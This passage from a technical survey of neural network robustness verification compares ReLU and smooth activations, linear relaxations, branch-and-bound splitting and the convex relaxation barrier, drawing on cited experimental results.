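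Depth is therefore not necessary for hardness. It is not sufficient either, since every tested verifier solves some deep networks. Soltanalian's shallow network suggests looking at the number of unstable ReLUs. With inputs anywhere between 0 and 1, the first three ReLUs of each clause receive values from −1/2 to 1/2, and the fourth receives values from −1/3 to 2/3. All 4m ReLUs are unstable because their inputs can be negative or positive, so branch and bound faces up to 2^(4m) combinations of phases. *Iterated Narrow Networks*, by Bournez and colleagues, likewise identifies the number of unstable neurons, rather than width or depth, as what governs the performance of complete solvers in practice.

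## The case that activation smoothness matters

Soltanalian's networks are hard to verify because every ReLU in them is unstable, so the shape of the activation function may matter as much as the number of layers. But there are two opposite claims about which shape is easier to verify.

One argument is that ReLU networks are easier to verify than networks with smooth activations. *Beyond ReLU*, an online guide to verification, calls ReLU "the verification king". Splitting ReLU inputs at zero finitely many times makes the network exactly linear on every piece, but no finite number of splits does this for tanh, the sigmoid or GELU. Language models such as GPT and BERT use GELU, which multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that input.

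The other claim is that networks with smooth activations are easier to verify, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough interval. A ReLU still has a corner on any interval around zero, however short.

### The error at a single neuron

We can compare the two by enclosing each function between parallel lines on an interval [l, u] and measuring the vertical distance between the lines, or band height. For an unstable ReLU, take lines with slope m. The difference ReLU(z) − m·z equals −m·l at the left end, 0 at zero and (1 − m)·u at the right end. With m between 0 and 1, the band height is therefore the larger of −m·l and (1 − m)·u. The two are equal at m = u/(u − l), which is DeepZ's slope, and this gives the smallest possible height:

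ReLU band height = −l·u/(u − l).

For a smooth function whose second derivative is at most B in size, take the slope of the chord between the end points. The function and the chord agree at both ends, and between them they differ by at most B(z − l)(u − z)/2. This is largest at the midpoint, where it equals B(u − l)²/8. The curve may stray that far above the chord and that far below it, so

smooth band height ≤ B(u − l)²/4.

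If the curve bends only one way on the interval, it stays on one side of the chord, and the limit is half as large.

On [−0.1, 0.1], the ReLU band has height 0.05, while the tanh band has height at most about 0.008, since B is about 0.77 for tanh. On [0.1, 0.3], the ReLU band is exact and the tanh band still has a small error. The table gives actual heights for bands with the chord's slope. It includes Swish, which multiplies z by the sigmoid of β·z and approaches ReLU as β grows.

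| Activation | [−0.1, 0.1] | [0.1, 0.3] | [−2, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| tanh | 0.00026 | 0.0019 | 0.57 |
| GELU | 0.0040 | 0.0038 | 0.95 |
| Swish, β = 1 | 0.0025 | 0.0024 | 0.76 |
| Swish, β = 100 | 0.05 | under 0.00001 | 1 |

Swish is smooth for every β, but at β = 100 it turns so sharply near zero that its band heights are practically those of ReLU. The important property is how much the function curves over the width of the interval, and we can infer little about that from smoothness alone. The formula for tanh gives a limit of 3.1 on [−2, 2], which is more than the function's whole output range, so smoothness guarantees nothing useful on wide intervals.

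On [−a, a] the ReLU band has height a/2, a quarter of the interval's width, so halving the width only halves the error. For a smooth function, halving the width divides the limit on the height by four. Splitting [0.1, 0.3] at its midpoint reduces the height of the tanh band from 0.0019 to about 0.0004 in one half and 0.0006 in the other. Splitting a ReLU's interval at zero removes the error, but splitting it anywhere else leaves one piece unstable. Splitting [−0.1, 0.3] at its midpoint, for example, reduces the height from 0.075 to 0.05 in one half and 0 in the other. Keeping the tanh band on [−2, 2] below 0.01 everywhere takes 18 equal pieces by the formula, while a ReLU is exact with two pieces split at zero.

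The comparison also depends on how many ReLUs are unstable. If zero is equally likely to fall anywhere inside an unstable interval of width w, the average band height of an unstable ReLU is w/6, or about 0.033 for w = 0.2. With 1 percent of neurons unstable, the figure Mao and colleagues give for typical networks, the average over all ReLUs is 0.0003, well below the 0.0019 of tanh on [0.1, 0.3]. With 20 percent unstable, the average is 0.0067, well above the tanh value. The two are equal when about 6 percent are unstable. Either claim can therefore be right, depending on the network and the perturbation size.

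### Choosing lines for sigmoid and tanh

Band height measures only one neuron, but a verifier needs a good bound at the output. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the narrower band does worse. The network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and two sigmoid neurons. The neurons receive x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, so both have the input interval [−2, 2]. The property holds if the difference between two scores is always positive.

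The lines that minimise the enclosed area have slope 0.204 and lie 0.055 apart. They give a lower bound of −0.079 on the difference, so the proof fails. The tangents at the two end points have slope 0.105 and lie about 0.34 apart, roughly six times as far, but they give a lower bound of 0.177 and prove the property. These flatter tangents reproduce each neuron's output range exactly, from 0.12 to 0.88, whereas the steeper lines widen it to between 0.06 and 0.94. The best choice combines both kinds of line and gives a lower bound of 0.307.

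A different output layer can reverse the ranking. If the output is the sum of the same two neurons, its true maximum is about 1.46. The area-minimising lines also give an upper bound of 1.46, while the end-point tangents give 1.55. Only the weights after the neurons have changed, since the intervals and the activation function are the same as before.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues also tested three existing tools, VeriNet, DeepCert and RobustVerifier, on 20 sigmoid networks, averaging the largest certified perturbation over 100 images per network. VeriNet had the best average on 13 networks and DeepCert on the other 7, but the gap between the top two was always under 3 percent. This is unsurprising because the two tools use similar tangents where the curve bends only one way. VeriNet uses the tangent at the midpoint of the interval, and DeepCert uses the tangent parallel to the chord. For tanh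 on [0.1, 0.3], these lines touch the curve at 0.2 and about 0.207.

Other choices of line, such as those of DeepPoly and CROWN, make a much bigger difference. In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) list results for both on the first 100 MNIST test images. CROWN verified more instances than DeepPoly on six of the eight networks. It verified 65 to DeepPoly's 30 on a small convolutional sigmoid network, but only 18 to DeepPoly's 38 on a tanh network with six layers of 100 neurons.

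Why not compute the best lines for the whole network? With one hidden layer, Zhang, Wu and colleagues do this by gradient search. With more layers the problem is no longer convex, because the lines chosen in one layer change the input intervals of the next. They fall back on a rule for each neuron that keeps its output range exact and then minimises the remaining area:

- Where the curve bends upwards, the upper line is the chord and the lower line is the tangent at the left end.
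- Where it bends downwards, the upper line is the tangent at the right end and the lower line is the chord.
- Where the chord is steeper than the curve at both ends, the two lines are the tangents at the ends.

They prove that this rule is optimal when every weight after the first layer is non-negative and the first-layer weights leaving each input all have the same sign. In such a network, all neurons reach their maximum at the same corner of the input box, so plain IBP already gives the exact range of every output. The proof therefore doesn't show that the rule is best for ordinary networks, whose weights have mixed signs. The evidence for those networks is experimental. On convolutional networks, the rule gave certified perturbations up to 122 percent larger than those of the other tools.

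### Bounding GELU, Swish and other functions

Sigmoid and tanh always increase and have one inflection point. GELU dips below zero before rising and has two inflection points, at about −1.41 and 1.41, so a handwritten rule for bounding it needs more cases. A tool without such a rule can break the function into operations it already supports, but this can produce very loose bounds.

*LinSyn* (Paulsen and Wang, 2022) gives an example of a loose bound on Swish, x · sigmoid(x), over the interval [−1.5, 5.5]. AutoLiRPA, a library for propagating linear bounds, first encloses sigmoid(x) between two lines and then bounds the product of x and that enclosure. This partly loses the information that both factors depend on the same x. The resulting lower bound is the line −0.15x − 0.495, which equals −1.32 at x = 5.5, where Swish is about 5.48.

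LinSyn bounds the function as a whole. It samples points on the curve and uses a linear program to find a line that lies above the samples with as little area under it as possible. A local optimiser then estimates how far the line must shift to clear the curve between the samples. dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas, checks the result, and LinSyn shifts the line further until the check succeeds. LinSyn finds the lower line the same way. Finding both lines typically takes less than a hundredth of a second.

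On a four-layer convolutional Swish network for MNIST, with perturbations of 8/255, this raised the certified share from 34 to 76 percent. On the corresponding GELU network, the share rose from 1 to 72 percent. There was no such gain on a standard LSTM, a recurrent network whose neurons multiply a sigmoid of one variable by a tanh of another, where AutoLiRPA certified 93 percent and LinSyn 91 percent. Paulsen and Wang explain that the two factors depend on separate variables, so decomposing the product doesn't discard information about a shared input.

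The solver check makes it expensive to adjust the lines afterwards. Modern verifiers do adjust them: α-CROWN, the bounding method inside α,β-CROWN, tunes the slopes by gradient descent to improve the bound at the output, and every new slope needs a sound offset. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, compute that offset directly. Their method, SLiR, fixes a slope m and sets

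b(m) = the maximum of f(x) − m·x over x in [l, u].

The line m·x + b(m) is then an upper bound on f for any slope m, and using the minimum of f(x) − m·x as the offset instead gives a lower bound. The maximum, b(m), occurs either at an endpoint or where the derivative of f equals m. For tanh, those interior points satisfy tanh(x) = ±√(1 − m). With m = 0.5 on [−2, 2], they are x = ±0.88, and the upper line is 0.5x + 0.27. DeepPoly's slope of 0.07 on the same interval requires an offset of 0.82.

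GELU, Swish and Mish (another product of x with a smooth function) have no closed formula for these points. For these functions, SLiR uses a limit on how steep the function can be to build two piecewise-linear curves once, one above the function and one below. It then computes each offset from the corners of those curves, which is fast enough to repeat at every step of gradient descent. It also restricts the slopes to those of the function's convex hull, because a better line exists for any slope outside that range.

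Kern and colleagues tested SLiR on four-layer convolutional MNIST networks, again with perturbations of 8/255 and 100 images per network. An attack that searches for counterexamples gives an upper limit on how many instances any verifier could prove.

| Activation | Attack limit | α-CROWN | LinSyn | SLiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 92 | 70 | 72 | 75 |
| Swish | 86 | 47 | 76 | 76 |
| Mish | 92 | 6 | not supported | 66 |
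| LiSHT, x·tanh(x) | 95 | 9 | not supported | 86 |
| AtanSq, arctan(x)² − x | 88 | 3 | not supported | 25 |
| LogLog, 1 − exp(−exp(x)) | 85 | numerical failure | 23 | 32 |

SLiR's gain over α-CROWN is small for GELU, where α-CROWN has its own hand-designed linear bounds, and very large for Mish and LiSHT. SLiR was also faster on Mish, taking about 6,200 seconds in total compared with 16,200 for α-CROWN. α-CROWN decomposes Mish into many elementary steps, which makes the network effectively deeper and slows back-substitution. For the other functions in the table that α-CROWN could handle, SLiR took 1.4 to 1.9 times as long as α-CROWN.

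On five-layer CIFAR-10 networks with perturbations of 1/255, SLiR increased the number of instances proved from 14 to 21 for GELU, from 5 to 23 for Swish and from 1 to 20 for Mish, out of about 60 for which the attack found no counterexample. Neither SLiR nor the baseline proved any of the 56 such instances for LiSHT.

### Splitting neurons that have no phases

Better linear bounds help with the bounding step of branch and bound, but until recently smooth networks benefited little from the branching step. α,β-CROWN could not split non-ReLU neurons until Shi and colleagues added GenBaB. Earlier tools that could split them, such as VeriNet, handled only S-shaped functions.

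To split a smooth neuron, a verifier must choose where to cut, which it doesn't have to do for ReLU. GenBaB chooses the point p that minimises the total area between the bounding lines on [l, p] and [p, u]. It computes p in advance for a fine grid of intervals and stores the results in a table, which takes 49 to 112 seconds per model for sigmoid, tanh, sine and GELU. During verification it looks up the nearest interval.

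GenBaB also has to choose which neuron to split. Computing the new output bound for every candidate would take too long, so GenBaB estimates it. It propagates linear bounds from the output back to the candidate neuron, then substitutes that neuron's stored linear bounds in terms of the network's inputs, which skips the layers between the neuron and the inputs. An older rule designed for ReLU networks drops the linear terms instead of substituting for them, which makes its estimate much cruder.

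Shi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 networks they had trained against attacks, with perturbations of 1/255 and a 300-second limit. They removed instances that plain CROWN could prove or an attack could refute, and kept 100 per network. In the table, "simple splitting" cuts every interval at its midpoint and chooses neurons with a generalised version of the older ReLU rule.

| Network (layers × neurons) | No splitting | Simple splitting | GenBaB |
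|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 4×100 | 28 | 34 | 58 |
| Tanh, 4×100 | 25 | 34 | 49 |
| Tanh, 6×100 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Sine, 4×100 | 4 | 9 | 60 |
| GELU, 4×100 | 44 | 64 | 82 |
| GELU, 4×500 | 27 | 39 | 39 |

Splitting clearly helps even though no neuron becomes exactly linear, because the remaining error only has to be smaller than the margin by which the property holds. For the sine network, most of the gain comes from the new rule for selecting neurons, which alone raises the count from 9 to 56. Better cutting points add 4 more. The rows can't be used to rank the activation functions by difficulty, because the filtering selects a different set of hard instances for each network.

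However, splitting did not help on two MNIST networks trained without any protection against attacks. With or without it, the verifier verified 62 instances for a nine-layer sigmoid network and 65 for a six-layer tanh network. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initial bounds on these networks were too loose for splitting to tighten them enough in time, possibly because of how the networks were trained.

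The most dramatic GenBaB result was on a one-layer vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. GenBaB verified 72 instances, compared with 3 without splitting. The model also contains ReLUs, and splitting only those verified 70, so nearly all of the gain came from ordinary ReLU splitting.

### What theory says about smooth networks

In theory, exact verification is harder for smooth activations. For ReLU networks, there is an algorithm that always decides verification. For networks that may also use the sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic version of ReLU, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) prove in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that such an algorithm exists if and only if one exists for Tarski's exponential function problem. That problem, open since the 1950s, is whether a procedure can decide every statement about real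 numbers built from addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function.

*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) still lists Tarski's problem as unsolved. A positive answer would follow from Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials. *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) gives a new proof of this implication. For an easier special case, *Verisig* (2018) proves that reachability is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, under mild assumptions on the weights.

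This difference matters little in practice. Suppose the property is that an output stays above zero on a closed box. If the minimum is positive, splitting the box finely enough proves the property, because even interval bounds become exact as the pieces shrink. If the minimum is negative, a fine enough search will find a counterexample. The procedure can run forever only if the minimum is exactly zero.

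Allowing a small tolerance removes that case, and with it the difference in complexity. The NP-completeness result of Bournez and colleagues covers smooth activations for this version of the problem. The verifier must return yes if some output comes within δ of the forbidden set and no if every output stays more than 2δ away, and it may return either answer in between. The hardness proof replaces each ReLU layer with a few smooth layers that approximate it as closely as required. A smooth network can therefore approximate any hard ReLU network, so smoothness alone does not make verification easy in the worst case either.

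### How much of the difficulty comes from the tools

Most verifiers support only ReLU, so a poor result on a smooth network may reflect missing software rather than a hard problem. The clearest evidence is GELU, whose apparent difficulty in 2022 came mostly from a missing set of bounding lines. AutoLiRPA, which decomposed the function, certified 1 percent of instances on the four-layer MNIST network. In a later test with the same architecture and perturbation size, α-CROWN with hand-made lines certified 70 of 100 instances and SLiR certified 75. LinSyn certified 72 percent in its original test and 72 of 100 in the later one, which suggests that the two tests are comparable.

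Adding support has also been laborious and error-prone. For the functions that both α-CROWN and SLiR support, Kern and colleagues count 1,340 lines of relaxation code in α-CROWN and 154 in SLiR. Shi and colleagues point out that an extension of the verifier Marabou reportedly proved 96 of 100 instances on a sigmoid network, although an attack had found counterexamples for 8 of the 100. At least 4 of the proofs must therefore have been wrong.

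Missing support explains much less about the results for sigmoid and tanh, which have had hand-derived linear bounds since 2018. On MNIST networks with six layers of 500 neurons, SLiR and α-CROWN each certified 33 of 100 sigmoid instances, while SLiR certified 21 tanh instances and α-CROWN certified 20. SLiR certified 64 instances for an ELU network with the same architecture, images and perturbation size. ELU equals x above zero and e^x − 1 below, so it is smooth but, like ReLU, exactly linear above zero. The higher count fits the idea that verifiers benefit from linear pieces, but it is weak evidence because Kern and colleagues trained the ELU network themselves and took the other two from an existing collection. They also report no upper limits from attacks for these three networks, so the sigmoid and tanh networks may be less robust.

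## The case that loose bounds are the cause

Better bounding lines removed most of the apparent difficulty of verifying GELU networks, which suggests that verifiers fail because their relaxations are too loose. On this simpler explanation, deep layers, curved activations and wide input intervals cause failures only by loosening the relaxation.

The claim that loose bounds cause verification failures is partly true by definition, because a verifier that relies on a lower bound fails to prove a true property exactly when the bound is not positive. To be testable, the claim must be that a tighter relaxation would solve more instances in the same computing time. Whether it would depends on how much other relaxations can tighten the bound, and on whether splitting the instance would do so faster.

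### The single-neuron convex barrier

The triangle relaxation limits every method that encloses each ReLU separately, and Salman and colleagues call this limit a convex relaxation barrier. It also applies to dual methods, which assign a penalty to violating each equation of the network. Any set of penalties gives a valid lower bound, and the method searches for the penalties that give the highest one. Salman and colleagues prove that the best penalties give a bound no higher than the triangle's, even when they are applied to the original equations, which contain the true ReLU. The same holds for sigmoid, tanh and other common activations, with the tightest convex enclosure of each curve in place of the triangle.

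The fast methods of 2019 only approximated the triangle relaxation, so their looseness might have come mostly from the approximation. To test this, Salman and colleagues solved the relaxation exactly, using linear programs to find the lower and upper bound of every hidden neuron, layer by layer, and then one more for each competing class. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes.

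They compared the results with a fast dual method by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, with attacks, and with a mixed-integer solver, which gives each unstable ReLU a yes-or-no variable for its phase and searches over the combinations for up to an hour. The table gives robust error on MNIST, the share of test images that some perturbation within ε can make the network misclassify. Counterexamples give a lower limit on this share and proofs give an upper limit. "Bound-trained" networks were trained to minimise the fast method's bound.

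| Hidden layers × neurons, training | ε | Mixed-integer solver, lower to upper limit | Exact triangle relaxation, upper limit | Fast dual method, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×100, normal | 0.02 | 10.2% to 13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| 2×100, normal | 0.05 | 53.4% to 94.0% | 98.0% | 99.4% |
| 2×100, against attacks | 0.05 | 6.1% to 11.4% | 23.3% | 33.1% |
| 2×100, against attacks | 0.1 | 16.3% to 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
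| 1×500, against attacks | 0.1 | 14.4% to 30.8% | 60.1% | 67.5% |
| 2×100, bound-trained | 0.1 | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |
| 2×100, bound-trained | 0.3 | 59.9% | 60.2% | 66.9% |

Salman and colleagues conclude that the exact solution does not significantly close the gap between the fast method's upper limit and the best lower limit. On the networks with normal or attack-based training, it closed between 3 and 36 percent of that gap. Closing a third of the gap is useful, but the computation required would rarely be practical for a verifier.

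Depth cannot be the problem in the network with one hidden layer. Interval bounds are exact for the first layer's weighted sums, so no earlier error carries over to the ReLUs. The relaxation still overstates the robust error by at least 29 percentage points, all because it encloses the 500 ReLUs one at a time.

Looseness also depends heavily on the weights. At ε = 0.1, the exact relaxation overstates the robust error of the 2×100 network by at least 27 percentage points after training against attacks, but by less than 3 after training on the bound. The relaxation, architecture and perturbation size are the same in both cases.

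In a second experiment, Salman and colleagues searched for the largest ε that each method could certify. On MNIST, the smallest ε at which an attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the certified value, except on the bound-trained networks, where it was less than 1.5 times. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times the certified value for every network. These figures come from only ten images per dataset, and they may overstate the looseness because an attack can miss a counterexample at a smaller ε.

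### Relaxing a neuron over all of its inputs

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* gets past the barrier by enclosing the ReLU together with the weighted sum before it. If the inputs x_i lie in a box, the tightest convex enclosure of ReLU(w·x + b) keeps the triangle's two lower bounds and replaces its upper line with a family of inequalities:

ReLU(w·x + b) ≤ Σ w_i(x_i − low_i) + ℓ(I)·(x_h − low_h)/(high_h − low_h), where the sum runs over the inputs i in a set I.

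Here low_i is the end of input i's interval that makes w_i·x_i smallest, and high_i is the other end. ℓ(I) is the value of w·x + b when each input i in I is at low_i and every other input j is at high_j. The family contains one inequality for each set I and input h outside it such that ℓ(I) ≥ 0 and ℓ(I ∪ {h}) < 0.

If h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and both inputs are between −1 and 1, then h1 ≤ 1 + x1 and h1 ≤ 1 + x2. The triangle relaxation's upper bound is only the average of these inequalities, h1 ≤ 1 + 0.5(x1 + x2), which is weaker than the two together.

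The loss can grow with the number of inputs. Suppose a ReLU receives the sum of 100 inputs, each between −1 and 1, with half at 1 and half at −1. The sum is zero, so the true output is zero, but the triangle allows any output up to 50. If I is the set of 50 inputs at −1, then ℓ(I) is zero and every remaining term on the right is zero, so that inequality alone forces the output to zero.

A neuron with 100 inputs can have about 5 × 10^30 of these inequalities. A verifier only needs the one that its current solution violates most, and it can find that one quickly by sorting the inputs by how far each has moved from its low end towards its high end. It then adds them to I in that order as long as ℓ(I) stays non-negative. The input that would make ℓ(I) negative becomes h.

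The paper builds two methods on this search. FastC2V runs DeepPoly once, reconstructs the point where the bound is worst, replaces each upper line that this point violates, and runs the substitution again. OptC2V solves the triangle relaxation as a linear program and then adds violated inequalities in three rounds. The table shows how many of the first 1,000 MNIST test images each method verified, with the average time per image in brackets.

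| Method | 6 layers × 100 | 9 layers × 200 | Small convolutional | Large convolutional, certified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 (0.7 s) | 259 (5.6 s) | 162 (0.9 s) | 652 (7.4 s) |
| FastC2V | 279 (8.7 s) | 392 (57 s) | 274 (5.3 s) | 691 (16 s) |
| Triangle, solved exactly | 201 (51 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 242 (23 s) | 743 (25 s) |
| OptC2V | 429 (137 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 436 (55 s) | 771 (102 s) |
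| Attack limit | 842 | 911 | 746 | 831 |

This is strong evidence that loose bounds cause failures. The networks and perturbations are identical in every row, yet OptC2V verifies more than twice as many images as DeepPoly on the first three networks. On six of the seven networks in the full experiment, FastC2V, which uses one well-chosen inequality, also verified more images than solving the weaker triangle relaxation exactly. On the nine-layer network it did so about 50 times faster.

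OptC2V also verified more images than kPoly, a multi-neuron method, on five of the seven networks. But on the nine-layer network it took almost an hour per image and left 383 images neither verified nor successfully attacked.

### Which functions a relaxation can bound exactly

Some of the looseness might come from how a network computes its function, in which case a different network for the same function could avoid it. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) ask whether, for a given relaxation and function, there is a ReLU network that computes the function and for which the relaxation returns the function's exact range on every input box. They consider continuous piecewise-linear functions, the only kind that ReLU networks can compute.

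| Relaxation | All such functions | Monotone | Convex | Monotone and convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input: IBP | no | yes | no | yes |
| One input: DeepPoly, lower slope fixed at 0 or at 1 | open | yes | yes | yes |
| One input: triangle | open | yes | yes | yes |
| One input: multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Several inputs: triangle | no | no | no | no |

The triangle relaxation can bound the convex function |x| exactly, but IBP cannot, whichever network computes it. For example, a network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x between −1 and 1, IBP bounds each term by 1 and returns an upper bound of 2. The triangle relaxation gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1, the true maximum.

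DeepPoly and the triangle have identical entries in the table, but the triangle allows more ways to build the network. A convex function that changes slope at ten points can use one ReLU per point, each opening left or right. The triangle is exact for all 1,024 combinations, while DeepPoly with lower slope 0 is exact for only one. Baader and colleagues suggest that certified training with tighter relaxations could therefore choose from more networks, if it overcame the optimisation problems that such relaxations cause.

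With two inputs, the triangle relaxation fails to give exact bounds even for max(x, y). The usual network computes this function as y + ReLU(x − y). For inputs between 0 and 1, the triangle's upper bound is y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, although the true maximum is 1.

Baader and colleagues prove that the triangle relaxation cannot give exact bounds for any finite ReLU network that computes the maximum of x and y. Such a network has finitely many linear pieces, so some point on the line x = y has a small neighbourhood in which every ReLU either keeps its phase or switches exactly on that line. They replace the whole network on this neighbourhood with a single ReLU and a linear term, which never loosens the triangle relaxation's bounds. The only network of that form that computes the maximum is y + ReLU(x − y), whose bound is inexact.

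The failure is surprising because max(x, y) is monotone, so its values at two corners of a box give its exact range. But exactness on every box is a strict requirement. Baader and colleagues also cite an earlier theorem that any continuous function on a bounded, closed domain has a ReLU network whose IBP bounds are within any chosen error of the true range. The "no" entries therefore rule out exact bounds but not very tight ones, at least for specially constructed networks.

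### Why joint relaxations are incomplete too

Multi-neuron relaxations are exact for every function in the one-input table, but Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that jointly enclosing enough neurons does not remove the barrier altogether. They consider the tightest possible layer-by-layer relaxation, which computes the joint convex hull of all neurons in each layer, however much computation that takes.

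Their example has inputs x1 and x2 between −1 and 1 and starts with

u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5), u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5).

The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|. The pairs (u1, u2) that the first layer can produce form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two line segments that continue along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The output is at least 1 everywhere on this set.

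A convex enclosure that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) must also contain their midpoint, (1, 1). The true network never produces that pair, but the output there is 0, so the relaxation cannot give a lower bound above 0. Later layers cannot rule out the point, because their constraints only connect neighbouring layers and contain no information about which inputs could produce it.

A verifier's lower bound can be loose whenever one part of a network produces a non-convex set and the next part reaches its minimum over the set's convex hull at a point outside the set. Mao, Zhang and Vechev show that enlarging the output weights makes this error arbitrarily large for any input polytope. For ReLU networks, the error can also be arbitrarily large relative to the true value.

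Treating several layers jointly does not solve the problem unless the relaxation covers the whole network. Even if it covers any consecutive 90 percent of the layers, Mao, Zhang and Vechev can insert layers between the two parts of the network that pass their inputs on unchanged. With enough of these layers, no jointly treated group reaches from the first part into the second, so the hull between them again loses information about the first part. The network still computes the same function, but the bound is no longer exact. The result extends to sigmoid and tanh networks, and all the proofs are formalised in the Lean proof checker.

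These results concern the worst network for each relaxation. They show that no fixed convex relaxation can be a complete verifier on its own, but they do not measure how loose a joint relaxation is on a typical trained network.

Rewriting the network is one of two changes that restore completeness. Mao, Zhang and Vechev prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent version that the best layer-by-layer relaxation bounds exactly. Their general construction adds layers that clip the output to its true range, so a verifier can't use it directly without already knowing that range. The result still distinguishes joint relaxations from the triangle relaxation, because no rewriting can make the triangle exact for max(x, y).

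A much weaker relaxation is enough for the maximum itself, provided it encloses ReLU(x − y) jointly with x and y. Such a relaxation gives ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, and adding y to both sides gives the exact upper bound of 1. This inequality is one of those in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*.

The other remedy is to split the inputs into pieces that remain convex through every layer. In the example with the spikes, three pieces are enough:

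- Where the first ReLU is inactive, u1 = 0 and u2 runs from 0 to 2.
- Where the first is active and the second inactive, u2 = 0 and u1 runs from 0 to 2.
- Where both are active, the pairs fill the triangle.

Each set is convex, and the minimum on each is exactly 1. In the first piece the second ReLU can still be unstable, so the joint relaxation finishes before every ReLU's phase is fixed. Mao, Zhang and Vechev prove that, in the worst case, branch and bound never needs more pieces with the best layer-by-layer relaxation than with a single-neuron relaxation, and they give an example where it needs exponentially fewer.

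However, their count assumes that the single-neuron method closes a piece only when every neuron is stable, because they want exact bounds. A verifier that only has to prove a property can close a piece as soon as the lower bound on that piece is positive, which often happens long before every neuron is stable.

### Cost per case and number of cases

The main objection to blaming loose bounds is that a verifier can compensate for them by splitting. Under branch and bound,

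total time ≈ number of cases × time per case.

A tighter relaxation reduces the number of cases but raises the time for each, so it helps only if it removes enough cases to make up for the extra time. Salman and colleagues' results suggest that splitting can be a better use of time. On the 2×100 network trained against attacks, at ε = 0.05, the exact triangle relaxation proved about 77 percent of the test images robust. The mixed-integer solver, which splits the problem into cases, proved about 89 percent robust within its one-hour limit.

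The times for the nine-layer network in the earlier table give a rough estimate of how many levels of splitting a tighter relaxation must save to match DeepPoly's total time. Each level can double the number of cases, so saving k levels divides the number by up to 2^k. The exact triangle relaxation took about 500 times as long as DeepPoly, so it would have to save about nine levels. FastC2V took about ten times as long and would have to save between three and four. The estimate assumes a balanced search in which every case takes as long as the original problem, whereas real verifiers reuse earlier work.

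The running example in Bunel and colleagues shows how a tighter bound can avoid case splits. The network computes y = −a − b, with a = ReLU(x1 + x2) and b = ReLU(−x1 − x2), on inputs between −2 and 2. The property is y > −5, and the true minimum is −4. Reluplex replaces the upper line of the triangle relaxation with a constant, here 4, so a and b can both equal 4 and the lower bound on y is −8. The triangle relaxation gives a + b ≤ 4, so y ≥ −4, which proves the property without a split.

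After a verifier with Reluplex's relaxation splits on the first ReLU, it can either recompute the other neuron's interval or keep the old one. In the case x1 + x2 ≥ 0, recomputing shows that b must be zero, which raises the lower bound to −4 and closes the case. With the old interval, b can still reach 4, so the lower bound stays at −8 and the verifier must split again.

Bunel and colleagues recommend recomputing such intervals with linear programs after each split, but they warn that the time spent on linear programs is one bottleneck of branch and bound. That time can grow sharply with network size. They also found that updating only some of the layers is enough for some problems, and that the gain does not rise in proportion to the number of intervals updated.

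Modern verifiers avoid this bottleneck by using linear bounds that a graphics processor can compute for thousands of branches in parallel. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN averaged 63,474 branches and 41 seconds per instance on one CIFAR-10 network, or about 0.65 milliseconds per branch. A relaxation that is much slower to compute has to eliminate a very large number of branches to compete.

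The number of cases also depends on which neurons the verifier splits. Li, Song and Li compared three rules for choosing them in α,β-CROWN, keeping the bounding method fixed. The rule by Bunel and colleagues estimates how much each split would improve the bound. A lookahead rule tries candidate splits before choosing one. Li, Song and Li's own rule finds the input where the linear lower bound is lowest and looks for the neurons whose relaxation error matters most there.

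| CIFAR-10 network | Rule by Bunel and colleagues | Lookahead rule | Rule by Li, Song and Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | 1,699 branches, 9.8 s | 6 branches, 10.3 s | 8 branches, 7.1 s |
| Wide | 33,533 branches, 25.2 s | 19,768 branches, 19.6 s | 52,884 branches, 30.9 s |
| Base | 63,474 branches, 40.7 s | 34,936 branches, 26.1 s | 48,757 branches, 29.4 s |

A few hard instances dominate these averages. On the deep network, the median was one branch or none under every rule. Still, choosing better neurons to split cut the average there from 1,699 branches to 8 without a tighter relaxation. Fewer branches do not guarantee a shorter running time, however. On the same network, the lookahead rule needed the fewest branches but took the longest, because trying out splits is slow.

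Li, Song and Li explain why a neuron's overall looseness is a poor guide to its effect. A ReLU with input interval [−2, 18] has a larger triangle relaxation than one with [−4, 4]. But if the relaxed network violates the property at a point where the first ReLU's input is 8 and the second's is 0, the relaxation's upper line is 1 above the true ReLU for the first neuron and 2 above it for the second. If both neurons have the same weight in the output, splitting the second removes twice as much error at that point as splitting the first.

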